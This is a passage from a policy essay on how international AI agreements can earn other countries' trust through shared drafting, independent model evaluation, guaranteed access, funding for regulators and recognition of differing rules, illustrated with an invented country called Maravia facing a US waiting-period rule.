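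An AI agreement could update its technical thresholds in the same way. This would still be too slow to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak, so some decisions would have to stay with whoever can act first. Other countries could at least help decide how long those decisions last.

### Evaluation that other states can check

Independent tests let a government judge a foreign regulator's ability and integrity from evidence. If testers from several countries find the same danger in a model, the Kenyan government, for example, doesn't have to rely on a warning from the US government.

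A few governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST. Kenya was the only African country at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. China, India and Brazil are not members, and Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the G77.

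The network has worked mostly on methods. At its first meeting, members agreed on principles for risk assessments, including transparency and reproducibility (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). It has since published a list of good practices and open questions for automated tests. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Members met again in Seoul in 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

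Shared testing methods make it easier for a Kenyan laboratory to repeat a British test. But they don't give Kenya the right to test an American model, and the laboratory can't repeat the test without access to the model.

Two proposals would spread the work of testing more widely. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the UN's scientific panel help develop a common framework for testing frontier models. That would let countries outside the network influence which dangers testers look for. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted independent evaluators as well as the government institutes, but had not settled whether those evaluators should test models before release, after it or continuously.

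Every additional tester raises the risk that dangerous details will leak. Tanner and colleagues' participants suggested separating what developers disclose to the public from what they show to evaluators. A small team with members from several regions could see the dangerous details, while everyone else would receive the results and a general account of the method.

In June, such a team could have checked whether the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave users anything they couldn't get from older models. India and Kenya would have known whether the American order responded to a serious danger, though they might still have doubted the motive. The team would also need a legal right to test the model, because a developer that can withdraw permission has some power over what the testers report.

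### Guaranteed access once users meet the safeguards

The American order of June restricted access by nationality, so a British hospital could not have regained access by improving its security. A guarantee would base access on published conditions instead. A bank might have to verify its employees' identities, keep records of how they used the model and confine it to the bank's own systems. Any bank that did so could use the model, whether in Accra or in Chicago. Foreigners could then judge the regulator's integrity by whether it restored access when it said it would.

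The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at Evian in June was much narrower. Rose and colleagues report that it would have exempted a limited number of partners from the American ban, and that delegates raised it mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the partners would have used the models to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. The National reported that European leaders lobbied for Europe to be a trusted partner, although the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries. The newspaper also quoted sources who presented the scheme as a way to keep China from catching up.

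Nobody published a list of partners or the criteria for becoming one. China would almost certainly have been left out. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt attended the summit as guests, so their leaders could make their case in person. More than 150 other UN members had no seat, guest invitation or representation through the EU. A hospital in Malawi could have had excellent security and still had no way to apply.

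On the summit's last day, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the AI organisation Beijing was planning. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of selected partners. A government that is not among those partners can see the advantage of China's offer without trusting China. Two weeks later, the United States lifted its controls, which removed the immediate need for an exemption but gave foreign users no promise about the next model.

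Wider access can spread dangerous capabilities. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help criminals exploit them, and each new customer adds another account that someone could steal. A government could also pass every security check and then use the model to break into journalists' phones.

The risk depends largely on the kind of access. A guarantee of access could cover specific work on the company's own servers, such as repairing hospital software, and end for any user who broke the conditions. Denying access to defenders is also dangerous, because banks in Accra and London may run the same faulty program. The case for access is weaker when a model helps attackers far more than defenders, as it might in designing biological viruses. In such cases, a regulator would do better to promise other countries the resulting vaccines than the model.

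Countries that buy AI can set their own conditions. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to enter markets. Barbados alone would have little chance of enforcing this against OpenAI, but the 18 heads of state and government who, by Macron's count, had signed the call would have a much better chance together.

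### Money and skills for regulators

An official who can't test a model has to rely on someone else's assessment of its safety. Training and equipment help that official judge a foreign regulator's ability, and may also signal the donor's goodwill.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

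In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News). The UN report lists no pledges. In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal in November.

The report's ideas for raising money are also voluntary. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, it would take $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Another is for creditors to cancel some of a country's debt if it invests the same amount in AI.

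Larger sums have been announced, but they are a poor guide to what regulators will receive. An African summit resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for AI. The UN report warns that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

Much of the existing help goes to companies. In February 2026 a forum in Nairobi announced access to computing power for 130 African innovators (UNDP, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026). That may produce useful farming or translation software, but it doesn't train anyone to inspect a chatbot. A German programme described in the UN report comes closer by teaching officials to assess algorithms and write rules for buying AI systems. Universities can also help. Kenya's JKUAT is a founding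 member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building that began work in July (JKUAT, 2026).

Aid can also buy a government's agreement without its trust. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A government might similarly agree to an AI rule to get a data centre and then fail to enforce the rule.

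Paying countries to accept rules is sometimes enough. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Both had joined by 1992. A committee with equal numbers of members from developing and developed countries runs the fund, so donors can't decide alone how to spend the money. The treaty has worked extremely well, and it didn't require India to trust American motives. But governments can measure chemical production much more easily than they can detect an unreported AI accident.

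The UN report favours paying countries as they reach agreed targets, so for AI the choice of target matters a great deal. Paying a country to adopt the donor's rule would only buy its agreement. A better target would be the ability to test a medical chatbot in two local languages, because the country would gain a regulator that could also find fault with the donor's rule. Donors may dislike that criticism, but the regulator's eventual support would mean more. The report also proposes giving beneficiaries seats on the fund's steering committee and publishing the fund's contributions and decisions, which would make it harder to trade grants for votes.

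### Recognition of different rules

A great power can also accept that another country's rule works, even if the text differs from its own. The EU, for example, would then have to trust regulators in Jakarta or Abuja, as it often asks others to trust regulators in Brussels. That could build goodwill by persuading other governments that the EU respects their judgement.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a report from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy with Aleksei Turobov as lead author, argues for this approach. The researchers analysed 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 by four regional and international forums: the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. They use the term "functional equivalence" for different mechanisms that achieve the same result. For example, they argue that ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's binding law can be equivalent ways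 to reduce bias in algorithms.

Local conditions give countries good reasons to want different rules. ASEAN's members have about 117 million informal workers, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025). A rule written for corporations with legal departments may do nothing for a street trader who gets loans through an app. The report also argues that where regulators are weak, helping companies comply works better than punishing them. This is plausible for a small firm that doesn't know how to test its software, but less so for a large one that hides a bad result.

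The main difficulty is showing that two rules are equivalent in practice. Policy documents record what governments intend, so even 327 of them can't show whether lenders in Manila treat applicants as fairly as lenders in Madrid. A voluntary standard that most companies ignore is not equivalent to an enforced law. The G20 and APEC both include the United States and China, so their documents are weak evidence of an approach independent of the major AI powers.

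Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem by checking each other's work. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials first assessed each EU country's inspectors, finishing in 2019. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, testing bodies outside the EU can assess products if their country has an agreement with the EU.

Nigeria shows how this might work when laws are less similar. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian bill that would require risk assessments but, unlike EU law, would not sort AI systems into levels of risk. The EU could ignore that difference and give Nigerian and European testers the same hiring software. If both groups found the same faults, the EU would have good grounds to accept Nigerian certificates for hiring software, and could stop accepting them if their quality fell.

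This approach suits products that a regulator can test one at a time. It is riskier for training frontier models, because a developer could move its work to the recognised country with the weakest rules, and an accident there could harm people everywhere.

### An illustration: the waiting period

Suppose the United States passes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. The US government then asks other countries to adopt the rule and report violations in their data centres. Maravia, an invented country, has a large American-owned data centre and two AI companies about two years behind the leaders. Its foreign ministry suspects the rule is meant to keep those companies behind.

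Maravian officials would want to know who decides that a model is "much stronger", why one model needs 60 days and another 90, and whether their own companies have to wait. If only American officials could answer these questions, Maravia might adopt the rule to protect its supply of chips but avoid looking closely at the data centre. The table shows how each term could change Maravia's judgement.

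| Term | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Share in drafting | Washington could set a threshold that catches Maravia's two companies | Maravia can seek an exemption for companies far behind the leaders |
| Independent evaluation | Maravia has only Washington's word that American companies waited | Evaluators from several countries check the companies' records |
| Guaranteed access | Washington could keep the new model from foreigners indefinitely | Maravian hospitals that meet the conditions get it when American ones do |
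| Money and skills | Maravia can't tell what the data centre is doing | Its regulator can inspect the data centre and question American findings |
| Recognition of different rules | Maravia has to copy the American law | Maravia can enforce an equally long wait through its own licensing system |

The two companies would probably care most about a share in drafting, because it could get them an exemption that would help them catch up. The foreign ministry might care more about evaluation, because an exemption would be of little use if American companies secretly ignored the rule.

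Some of these terms conflict. Guaranteed access could defeat the purpose of the wait if a Maravian company used the new model for AI research while the model's developer was not allowed to. The developer could also open a subsidiary in Maravia to do that research. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict research use by every customer working at the frontier, in any country. Maravia's hospitals could still use the model, and so could its two companies if the exemption covered them and they were not working for one of the leaders.

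Testing also uses up time that other governments need for review. If independent tests took 45 days, a 60-day wait would leave those governments 15 days to read the results and object, while a 90-day wait would leave 45. Neither is long enough to negotiate separately over each model. Countries would have to agree beforehand which test results require the longer wait, and let the evaluators apply that standard.

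Recognition would also have limits. Maravia might offer a 30-day wait with a government inspector inside each laboratory, and argue that this was as safe. Nobody has enough experience with such rules to know whether that is true, and the shorter wait would give developers a reason to move their research to Maravia. It would be safer for the United States to accept a different way of enforcing the wait than to accept a shorter one.

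If Washington paid Maravia's inspectors directly, the opposition in Maravia's parliament could dismiss their findings as bought. A pooled fund that Maravia helped oversee would reduce that problem, though it would probably take longer to set up.

Even with all five terms, a later American president might abandon the rule. The agreement could end Maravia's duty to report on the data centre as soon as Washington shortened the wait for its own companies. American officials would then have a reason to keep their promise, and Maravia would lose less if they broke it.
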